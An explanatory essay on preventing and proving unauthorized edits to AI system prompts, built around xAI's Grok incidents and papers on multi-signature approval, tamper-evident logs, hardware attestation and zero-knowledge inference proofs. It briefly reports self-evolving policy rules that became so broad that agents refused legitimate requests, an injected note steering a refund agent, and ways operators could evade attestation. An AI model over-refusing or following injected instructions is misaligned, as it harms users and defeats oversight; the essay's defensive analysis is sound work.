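At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of Grok's reply bot on X. Grok then began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that this happened when people asked about a baseball player's salary and how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. CNBC reproduced the behaviour.

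VentureBeat reprinted xAI's full explanation. xAI said the edit was unauthorised, directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and circumvented the existing code review for prompt changes. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) attributed the edit to an employee. xAI didn't name the person, explain how they got round the review, or say when the edit stopped affecting replies, so outsiders can check little of its account.

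xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code. It also promised further checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review, and a team that would watch Grok's answers around the clock.

### What followed the promises

Less than eight weeks later, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update to other code at about 11 p.m. on 7 July brought back instructions the company had stopped using. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI said its team noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July, so Grok must have kept running with the update for at least about three more hours. The monitoring seems to have worked, but the response was slow.

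The published prompts only partly matched this behaviour. Fortune (2025) reported on a new published version that told Grok to treat media viewpoints as biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. But xAI blamed other lines, including one that told Grok not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. Willison writes in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line doesn't appear in the published history. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison recommended that it publish each prompt automatically on deployment.

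xAI continued to publish its prompts for a while. The Future of Life Institute's comparison *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) credited it with releasing them regularly. Anthropic also published prompts for its Claude apps, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and three Chinese developers published none for their frontier systems. But xAI's GitHub page shows that the prompt repository last changed on 18 November 2025, although the company updated other repositories there as late as 10 September 2026. Either xAI stopped publishing Grok's prompts, or it left them unchanged for almost ten months, which would be surprising because it changed them several times in July 2025 alone.

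The company's later documents don't make clear whether it kept its other promises. In its August 2025 risk framework, xAI (2025) said that it monitors Grok's public replies and responds rapidly to problems. In its June 2026 framework, xAI (2026) lists system prompts among its safeguards and insiders among the threats it plans for. It doesn't mention reviewing prompt changes or publishing prompts there, though it may still do both.

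Even a complete set of prompts wouldn't explain every change in a chatbot's answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suggests xAI may have adjusted the model itself. A company can thus change a chatbot's behaviour by other means while following every rule for editing its prompt.

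### Separating authors from approvers

Separation of duties means that no one person can both write a policy change and put it into effect. xAI already had a review process in May, but an employee could avoid it. The employee might have edited the live prompt directly, without going through the repository where colleagues review changes, or might have put the change into the repository and approved it alone.

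These two routes need different controls, and adopting only one leaves the other route open. If the repository rejects any change that a second person hasn't approved, the employee can't approve the edit alone. If the live system loads prompts only from the reviewed repository, and no employee's account can write directly to the live system, the employee can't bypass the repository.

The table applies each control to both versions of the May edit. It assumes that the employee couldn't also change the harness.

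| Control | Employee edits the live prompt directly | Employee approves the change alone in the repository |
|---|---|---|
| Repository requires a second person | No effect | Prevents it |
| Live system loads only from the repository | Prevents it | No effect |
| Harness requires signatures from two people | Prevents it | Prevents it |
| Public log of repository changes | No effect, because the edit never enters the log | Reveals it |
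| Harness loads only text that is in the public log | Prevents it unless the employee logs the text, which reveals it | Reveals it |
| Behavioural tests before release | No effect | Probably prevents it |
| Behavioural tests on the live system | Reveals it | Reveals it |
| Fast rollback | Shortens it | Shortens it |

Of the remedies xAI promised, only the additional checks could have prevented the edit. Publishing prompts and monitoring replies could have revealed it sooner, although X users noticed it within the day.

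A second reviewer helps only if they can see what will change. xAI said its July failure came from an update to other code that altered the prompt as a side effect. The company didn't say whether anyone had reviewed that update. If someone had, they might have approved a few harmless-looking lines without knowing they would add old instructions to every reply. The harness should therefore assemble the complete prompt before and after each proposed change to code or policy, and show reviewers the difference. At the shop, a reviewer who saw "$200" replaced by "$2,000" on its own line would be much more likely to catch the mistake than one who had to find it in a page of rewritten advice on tone.

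### Keys that no single person can use

The live system can also check for two approvals itself, rather than rely on the repository's check. Suppose the heads of finance, customer support and security each hold a private key, and the harness accepts a policy only if at least two of them have validly signed the same record. A clerk in finance writes a new limit of $300. The heads of finance and support read and sign it, and the harness loads it. If the head of finance writes the change, the other two have to sign.

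Requiring two of the three signatures has an advantage over requiring signatures from two particular people. Suppose each key holder has a probability p of signing a bad policy or losing the key to a thief, independently of the others. The chance that an intruder or a rogue employee can get two signatures is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

which is about 0.03% if p is 1%, compared with 1% for a single key. If each holder is reachable 90% of the time, at least two are reachable 97.2% of the time. Two particular people would both be reachable only 81% of the time, and staff who can't get a signature are likely to look for a way round the rule.

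Assuming that two managers approve edits independently is optimistic. They tend to have the same boss, they may rely on the same misleading summary, or one may sign whatever the other has signed.

Another method splits a single private key into shares. In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis. If the key is 7 and the line is y = 7 + 3x, the three holders receive the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and so the key, while one point is consistent with any key. Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, so that one share reveals nothing. But whichever computer combines two shares has the whole key and could keep a copy. Threshold signatures avoid this because each holder computes part of the signature and nobody reassembles the key.

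The shop would probably do better with separate keys, because they are simpler and the record shows which two people signed. Threshold signatures make more sense where the checking software accepts only one signature.

Companies also have to avoid relying more and more on whichever signing key is most convenient. In *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines*, the tested system had two developer keys, and one was used for more than 80% of the signing at the largest workload. The design assumes that attackers can't get the private keys, and it leaves insiders out of scope. The paper lists threshold signing among the additions needed to deal with insider attacks, but the researchers didn't build it.

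A two-person signature would have stopped the May edit whichever route the employee took, provided that the harness behind Grok checked the signature. It is the only control in the table that would have done so on its own. It would not have stopped an edit that two employees agreed to make.

### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

An intruder or an embarrassed employee may want to delete the evidence of an edit, so an ordinary edit history isn't enough. An append-only log lets people add entries, and outsiders can tell if anyone changes or removes old ones. *Verifiable Manifest Signing* describes such a log for manifests, which are signed records of an agent's tool requests. The same design would work equally well for versions of a policy.

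The log hashes each entry and then combines the hashes in pairs until only one remains, called the root. If h₁ to h₄ are the hashes of four versions of the refund policy, and ‖ again joins values end to end, the calculation is

h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

To show a customer that version 3 is in the log, the shop supplies that version's text along with h₄ and h₁₂. The customer hashes the text to get h₃, combines it with h₄ and then with h₁₂, and compares the result with the published root. If the shop had altered version 3 after publishing the root, the two wouldn't match. The customer doesn't need the other versions, and even with 50,000 entries in the log, the proof takes only 16 hashes.

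This works only if someone outside the shop keeps the old roots. Otherwise the shop could rewrite version 3, rebuild the tree and publish a new root as if it were the original. A public GitHub repository gives similar protection, since anyone who kept an old copy can detect a rewritten history. But the repository can't reveal text that nobody put in it, which was the problem in July.

In tests with up to 50,000 manifests, signing, checking and logging added less than 5% to the running time. Checking a manifest took 3.8 to 4.8 milliseconds on average in four simulated settings, including healthcare and finance. A shop changes its policy far less often than its agent calls a tool, so it would hardly notice the delay.

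The researchers also removed one component at a time, which shows fairly directly what a log is good for:

| Configuration | Invalid requests accepted | Completeness of the audit record |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.8% | 99.5% |
| Without the log | 1.9% | 42.3% |
| Without signatures | 18.7% | 74.1% |

Without the log, the system still rejected invalid requests almost as well, but it was much worse at showing afterwards what had happened. Signatures accounted for most of the prevention. The workloads were synthetic and the researchers chose the kinds of invalid requests, so the exact rates wouldn't carry over to a policy store.

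Another result was that about one in five signature checks failed at every workload, and delays in sending the checking software updates about withdrawn keys contributed substantially. If the shop dismisses an employee who holds a key, it needs to confirm that every server rejects that key and still accepts everyone else's.

A public log can help stop unauthorized edits, as well as reveal them, if the harness waits before loading a new policy. Suppose the harness accepts a policy only after it has been in the log for an hour. If an employee logged an unauthorized edit at 3:15 a.m., others would have until 4:15 to notice and block it. The delay is a real obstacle if an automatic alert wakes the approvers, but it does little if someone has to happen to read the log.

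### Tests on every change, and fast rollback

Reviewers can read a sentence correctly and still misjudge its effect on the model. A behavioural test runs the proposed prompt on a fixed set of questions and compares the answers with those under the current prompt. If an edit affects a share f of answers, the chance of seeing at least one affected answer among n questions is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A test of 100 questions has a 99.4% chance of catching an edit that spoils 5% of answers. The May edit affected far more than 5%, since Grok brought up South Africa in threads on all sorts of subjects. Even a small test with questions on baseball and television would have exposed the edit if it had gone through the test. Because edits can skip the test, companies also need to run the same questions against the live system every few minutes.

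General questions would not have revealed the February edit, which mattered only when someone asked about misinformation. A test set needs questions on subjects where an employee might be tempted to interfere, such as the company's owner. The shop's test set should include questions about refunds just above and just below $200.

After the July failure, xAI ran experiments to find which lines of the prompt had caused the replies. It singled out instructions to match the tone of a post and to keep the reply engaging, which led Grok to reinforce hateful threads. A careful reader could easily approve these lines because they look harmless. Tests before release might have caught the problem, but only if they included threads in which other users had already posted extremist views.

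Rollback limits the damage from bad edits that get through. The shop should be able to republish the last good policy under a new version number within minutes, without its authors having to write anything. If old instructions came in through other code, as xAI says they did in July, restoring only the prompt file would leave them in place, so it is safest to restore the last complete release, including the code that assembles the prompt.

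### Emergency edits

Companies keep a faster route for changing prompts because a bad reply can do harm before reviewers are available. If customers discover at midnight that a certain phrase gets the refund agent to issue refunds it shouldn't, the shop won't want to wait until morning for two department heads to approve a fix. But a dishonest employee would naturally choose the fast route too, and if staff use it every week, it soon replaces the ordinary process.

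xAI made an edit of this sort in mid-July 2025 that was both quick and visible. Willison (2025) quotes the company as saying that it had changed the prompts and shared the details on GitHub. One new line told Grok to base its answers on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Outsiders could read the wording and judge whether it fitted the problem.

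The shop can restrict what one person may do in an emergency. The employee on call could hold a separate key that the harness accepts only for a short list of actions the approvers have signed in advance, such as restoring the previous release, lowering the refund limit to zero, or sending every request to staff. Someone who stole this key could stop refunds for a night but couldn't raise the limit to $2,000. An employee also couldn't use the key to add a political instruction to the prompt, because no approved action would contain that text.

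If none of the prepared actions fits, someone has to write a new sentence. A second person should still approve it, perhaps by phone and with less time to think. The harness can keep the new text temporary by rejecting any emergency record that expires more than, say, four hours ahead. It should also enter the edit in the public log and alert all three key holders at once, so that people always notice when someone uses the fast route.

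If the emergency edit closed a loophole at midnight and the old prompt came back automatically at 4 a.m., the loophole would come back too. So if the edit expires before a permanent version has two signatures, the agent should stop issuing refunds and pass refund requests to staff. The harness should also refuse a second emergency edit on the same subject without full approval. Otherwise, an employee could keep a temporary rule indefinitely by renewing it every four hours.

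### Edits that leadership orders

These controls do little to stop an edit that the head of the company wants. That person can tell both key holders to sign, and the edit is then properly reviewed, tested and authorised. Often the edit should go through, since leaders are entitled to set policy. But it is a failure for people such as customers to whom the company has promised something different.

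According to the radio station WUSF (2025), a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer changed to low fertility rates, one of Musk's concerns.

The New York Times tested the effect of such edits more systematically by putting 41 political questions to Grok under the system prompts xAI had used at different times, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes. By 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, though Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion. A business version of Grok that didn't use these prompts gave much more neutral answers. The comparison is good evidence that the wording of the prompts caused much of the shift.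 It doesn't establish who ordered each edit, and Fortune considered it unclear whether Musk was driving the changes.

Reporters could run this test only because they had the old prompts. Public access to prompts is the main protection against edits by a company's leaders, but those leaders can also end that access. A legal or contractual duty to disclose is harder to drop. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories include the system prompt in a report on each model, as the Future of Life Institute notes. One copy per report would miss most of the changes to Grok's prompt in July 2025, when it changed several times in ten days. A duty to log every version would cover those changes, if outsiders could also confirm that the logged text was the one in use.

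A company could go further and give an outside auditor a veto by having the harness require the auditor's signature on certain changes, such as removing a right that the shop has promised its customers. Making the auditor one of three key holders wouldn't be enough, because two managers could still sign without the auditor. Few companies would accept a veto over a whole prompt, but it is reasonable for a few sentences that other people rely on.

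### Programs that edit policy

Some systems write their own rules, learning from past attacks or mistakes without waiting for a person. The editor is then a program with legitimate access, but breaking into the process is still different from getting a bad result out of it. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, found that direct attempts to tamper with one such system failed, but its approved learning process still produced rules so broad that agents refused legitimate requests.

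If the shop's agent learns from a fraudulent refund, for instance, it might propose a rule against refunding any coffee machine. A signature would show only that the usual program wrote the rule. The shop should let that program propose rules but never approve them, and should test each proposed rule on a set of ordinary refunds that ought to go through before asking two people to sign it.

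## Proving to outsiders which policy was applied

Suppose the shop publishes its refund policy, and the agent rejects a valid warranty claim for a $180 coffee machine. The model may have misjudged the claim, or the harness may have loaded a different policy under which such claims are rejected. The customer receives the same refusal in both cases, and a regulator with a copy of the published policy can't tell which happened. Publishing the prompt, as xAI did, or signing it doesn't prove which policy was applied, because the harness may load a different one.

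The customer needs assurance that an output came from running the stated program on the stated input. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) calls this computational integrity. An operator can provide it with a mathematical proof or, much more cheaply, with special hardware.

### How hardware attestation works

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and the cloud company's management software. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software and configuration it is running. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe the procedure, which has four steps:

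1. The environment loads a program and computes a measurement m, which is a hash of the program.
2. The program receives a request x, produces a response r, and computes d = Hash(x, r).
3. The platform signs m and d with a key that the operator can't read.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the platform's certificates, compares m with the value for the approved program, and recomputes d from the request and the response.

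The last step works because the program's code is public. Anyone can compute the expected m and read the code to confirm that it calculates d from the real request and response. If the operator changes one line of the program, m no longer matches. To prevent a replay, the verifier can send a random number for the hardware to include in the signed statement.

### What the measurement has to cover

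Attesting the harness doesn't automatically attest the policy. If the harness reads the refund limit from a file after the environment has measured the program, the measurement m is the same whether the file contains $200 or $2,000.

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a design that avoids this. A public agency uses a language model to score grant applications against a rubric, which plays the same part as the shop's refund policy. The measurement covers the rubric, the prompt template, the model weights, the software that runs the model, and the security settings. The shop would need a similar list:

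| Left out of the measurement | What the shop could do without changing m |
|---|---|
| Refund policy | Load a different limit |
| Code and template that assemble the prompt | Drop the policy, or add a sentence after it |
| Model weights | Use a model trained to reject claims |
| Settings that select the policy | Load the wholesale branch's rules |

The verifier also needs to know which hashes are acceptable. In Bicakci's design, the agency signs a list of approved hashes when it adopts the policy and stores the list in a public log, so it can't change the list unnoticed after a complaint. For each application, the environment signs a record with hashes of the original file, the complete model input and the output. An auditor can then check that the agency scored the file the applicant submitted and didn't alter the score afterwards. Bicakci doesn't report tests of a working system.

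As with a pinned hash, including the policy in m means publishing a new approved value after every edit. The shop could instead have the measured program hash the policy as it loads it and add that hash to the signed statement:

d = Hash(policy, x, r)

A customer could then recompute d from the published policy, the claim and the reply. This is just as secure, as long as the measured code puts the same text it hashed into the prompt.

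Some companies already use attestation for AI services, but outsiders can't always repeat the check. According to Bicakci, Microsoft's confidential inference service publishes a verifiable policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt. Google's Private AI Compute gives a server its credentials only after validating the server's attestation "against internal reference values", according to Google's technical brief, quoted in noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. This protects the service from a tampered server, but a customer would need those values, or some other published ones, to confirm which policy the server loaded.

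### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin and colleagues built a system for developers who want to keep their agent private but prove that a public guardrail checks it. A wrapper program contains the guardrail and its settings, and every input, output and tool call passes through it. The environment measures the wrapper before loading the developer's agent, so the measurement doesn't include the agent.

The agent's system prompt stays private. If the refund shop used this system, customers could verify that a particular content filter had checked the agent's reply, but not that the agent had received the published refund policy. The shop would have to put the policy in the guardrail's measured settings for the proof to cover it.

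The researchers tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using GPT-5.1 on Amazon's cloud. They changed a line of the guardrail 10 times, a byte of the attestation 100 times, and the response 100 times, and verification detected every change. These were the average times:

| Step | Ordinary server | With Proof-of-Guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 checks the content | 0.42 s | 0.55 s |
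| Agent responds (same test set) | 2.05 s | 2.83 s |
| Loki, a fact-checking program, checks the claims | 15.96 s | 20.41 s |
| Agent responds (same test set) | 1.93 s | 2.41 s |
| Environment produces the attestation | – | 0.098 s |
| User verifies it | – | 0.005 s |

The delay of 25–38% is tolerable for a chatbot. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour, mainly because the whole guardrail program has to stay in the protected memory. For most businesses, the increase from about $8 to $140 a month isn't a serious objection.

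GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard both ran on other companies' servers. The measured code specifies which services the wrapper calls and can confirm that they are genuine. It can't show what those services did with the request, so users have to decide whether to trust them.

Jin and colleagues insist that developers shouldn't advertise the result as proof of safety. In their tests, Llama Guard caught only 54% of unsafe content, and only 59% of the items it flagged were unsafe. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and design an agent whose harmful answers get past it. For instance, a financial news agent could present a valid proof alongside false investment advice.

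The private agent might also exploit a flaw in the wrapper to run commands inside the environment, which would bypass the guardrail without changing m. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only prompt text from the developer, and no executable code. They also want researchers to establish which guardrails count as good practice, since few users will read the code.

### Attesting rules derived from a request

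*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) applies attestation to rules that a model writes for a single task. It is designed for regulatory sandboxes, the controlled settings in which the EU's AI Act lets authorities examine AI systems before release. A planning model reads the user's prompt before the agent sees any untrusted content. It lists the tool calls it expects, in order and with their parameters. Software adds the system calls those tools need, the applicable privacy law and the conditions for stopping. The environment attests that this list came from that prompt.

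A reference monitor inside the environment then compares each tool call α with the expected call eⱼ at that position, and allows it only if

H(α) = H(eⱼ)

If the prompt asks for a $180 refund on order 1042, the list might contain a lookup of that order followed by a refund of $180. If a note in the order leads the agent to attempt a $450 refund instead, the hashes differ and the monitor blocks the call.

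KNOX records each step i, allowed or blocked, in a chain of hashes:

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the hash of that step's record. The hardware signs the final value, so removing or reordering a step would invalidate the evidence. In tests with three agent models, the monitor blocked every tool call that departed from the list. The extra work added less than 1% to the running time of models already inside a trusted execution environment.

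KNOX's signed measurement can't show that the system installed its operating-system filters, because the hardware measures the system at launch, before these filters exist. KNOX applies the filters for each prompt because code inside a tool can make system calls that the monitor doesn't detect. In one test, the monitor alone stopped 74% of prohibited system calls, and adding the filters stopped all of them. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of the measurement and leave a fix to future work.

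A valid record also doesn't show that the derived rules are right. If the planning model misread $180 as $1,800, the monitor would enforce the mistake and the attestation would still be genuine. One rule also relies on another language model to judge whether a disclosure breaks privacy law. This check blocked every unlawful disclosure by two of the agent models, but only 81.8% of those by the third.

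Exact matching would be awkward for a working refund agent, which often can't know the right amount until it has looked up the order. Duddu and colleagues accept that KNOX may block some useful actions, because a regulator can use the share of blocked actions to decide whether an agent is ready for release. The regulator would also want the shop's $200 limit in the measured configuration, because rules derived from one customer's request might not include it.

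### Signed receipts

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) adds a signed receipt to the replies of an ordinary model API and needs no special hardware. The issuer hashes the client's request and the reply, then signs the two hashes together. When a reply arrives in pieces, a chain of hashes reveals any missing or reordered piece.

Guan is partly concerned with intermediaries. An earlier audit identified 17 unofficial services that claimed to offer well-known models, and 45.83% of the endpoints it evaluated failed a check of the model's identity. A receipt from the original provider would help a client detect whether a reseller had altered a request or reply.

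Suppose the shop's server secretly adds "reject all warranty claims" to the prompt and the model refuses the customer's claim. The AEX receipt would have a valid signature and correctly link the claim to the refusal, but it wouldn't reveal the added rule. AEX lets an issuer include a hash of the request after any changes, but this is optional, so a dishonest shop could leave it out. Guan states that the receipts don't show that no hidden prompt exists, that a particular model ran, or that the issuer is honest. A customer can still use a receipt to prove later that the agent promised a refund.

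### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. For a language model, the provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that binds the provider to those weights without disclosing them. With each reply, the provider supplies a proof that the committed model produces that output from a given input. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights and doesn't have to trust a chip maker or cloud company.

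The obstacle has been speed. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, says that producing such proofs used to be many orders of magnitude slower than running the model, but that researchers have been closing the gap over the past two years. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve, which Anthropic and outside collaborators released in November 2026, proves about 110 tokens of the same model per second on one H100 graphics processor, so 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds.

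Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that a proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB and that an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. It also reports that the commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites a proving time per graphics processor of 71 to 93 times prefill, the time the model normally takes to process its input text.

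Proving every refund decision would be hard to justify with that much overhead. Instead, a signed receipt could fix each request and reply, and customers could demand a proof later. If 1% of them did, and each proof took 80 times as long as prefill, proving would add about 80% to the shop's prefill costs. The shop couldn't predict who would ask, so it would have a reason to use the right policy for everyone.

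*Sable* (2026) needs 40 to 64 times less proving time per parameter and token than the older zkLLM, partly because it ran on a faster graphics processor. It doesn't hide the model's weights, but this is a drawback only if the weights are private. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, while its own protocol committed to the whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds. This protocol's guarantee is weaker because it relies on what the paper calls separability assumptions instead of cryptographic ones.

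FlashProve isn't ready for the refund agent. It handles only 1,024 tokens, and a policy, an order record and a complaint could easily exceed that. It also proves the output of an integer-arithmetic version of the model, while providers normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary floating-point replies matched the integer model's top choice at every position. A provider could therefore use the right model and still be unable to prove its reply under the exact check. Anthropic hasn't announced any plan to use FlashProve in its commercial services.

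The proof covers the policy only if the verifier knows what text the model received. Infobae describes a check that uses the commitment, the question and the answer. A customer with the published policy, the order record and the exact template could assemble the input and check the proof against it. If the shop had added a secret sentence, the proof would be for a different input and the check would fail. But if part of the prompt is legitimately confidential, the customer can't assemble the input.

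FlashProve-Next, a separate project despite its name, addresses this by committing to hidden prompts along with the weights. The provider can then prove that it used the committed prompt without showing it to anyone. To save time, the system checks only random samples of the computation. If half the work were wrong, ten samples would almost certainly reveal it. But a dishonest provider can discard a failed attempt and try again in private, so the strongest mode uses 315 samples. Proofs are still slow even in a weaker mode, where a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

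The thresholds matter more for a refund decision, where replacing "approved" with "rejected" may change only one token. By default, FlashProve-Next may accept a reply even if the provider replaced just under half of its tokens. Song chose this setting to catch a provider that saves money by using a cheaper model, and says that the system doesn't protect against small changes to the output. Lowering the thresholds to 10% would require 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times the proving work, and still wouldn't guarantee catching a single changed word. The hardware method detects such a change because it signs a hash of the complete reply.

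### Attestation when the operator is the adversary

Hardware attestation is more practical at present, but its guarantee depends on the hardware manufacturer. Someone with the manufacturer's signing keys, or with knowledge of a serious flaw in its firmware, might be able to forge an attestation. Bicakci considers this possible for states with detailed knowledge of the processor. The risk is remote in a dispute over a coffee machine, but less so for a government that wants to verify a rival's AI system.

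Physical access is a more immediate problem. Duddu and colleagues exclude attacks that require it, and note that recent attacks have extracted secrets from trusted execution environments by intercepting data on its way to memory. A shop that hosts its own server has that access. If an attack exposed a signing key, the shop could produce convincing evidence for a policy it never loaded. Renting the server from a cloud company reduces this risk, as long as the shop and the cloud company don't collude.

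Side channels, such as a program's running time or how it uses memory, can also leak secrets without anyone opening the machine. They mainly threaten the confidentiality of the weights and the policy. Mathematical proofs are vulnerable too, since the time FlashProve takes to produce one may reveal something about the weights, according to Infobae.

An operator can also comply selectively. It could run the attested agent for auditors and another one for customers, so customers should treat a missing attestation as a failure. If the model's answers vary from run to run, the operator could also question the attested agent several times and send only the answer it liked best, which would have a valid signature like the others. To prevent this, the measured program could accept each claim only once, but it would need a record of past claims that the operator can't reset.

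### Secret policies and later additions

Operators sometimes have good reasons to hide a policy. If the shop published its rules for spotting fraudulent claims, dishonest customers would work around them. It can publish a hash instead, but a plain hash of a short policy is easy to guess. A customer who suspects that the rule is "Refunds above $X need approval from a member of staff" can hash the sentence for every amount up to $10,000 and find the match almost instantly. The shop should therefore add a long random value, known as a salt:

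c = H(salt ‖ policy)

A customer who sees the same c in every attestation learns that the shop used the same text each time, but not whether the text is fair. An independent auditor can receive the salt and the policy, confirm that they produce c, and read the rules. Bicakci recommends that someone other than the agency keep the list of approved hashes, because an agency that controls the list has a conflict of interest.

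Text that the harness adds later is harder to verify. If the environment measures the correct policy and the harness then loads a memory note that tells the agent to reject claims from a certain postcode, the measurement still matches. The measured code could refuse to load any notes, but then the agent couldn't use what it had learned. Bicakci's design includes a hash of the complete model input in each signed record, so an auditor who had every other part of that input could detect the note. But notes differ between conversations, so there is no single approved hash to compare against, and someone has to read a sample of the inputs.

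The model can ignore the $200 limit and approve a $450 refund even when there is complete evidence of its input. An attestation would then show that the shop hadn't substituted the policy, so the fault must lie in how the model responded to it. A mathematical proof would show only that the model had produced the wrong answer.

To prove it enforced the limit, the shop would have to run its payment-checking code inside the measured environment and make that code the only way to issue a refund. A regulator could then verify that no refund above $200 went through without approval. A person would still need to review the customer's valid $180 claim that the agent rejected, because the agent never submitted a payment for the code to check.
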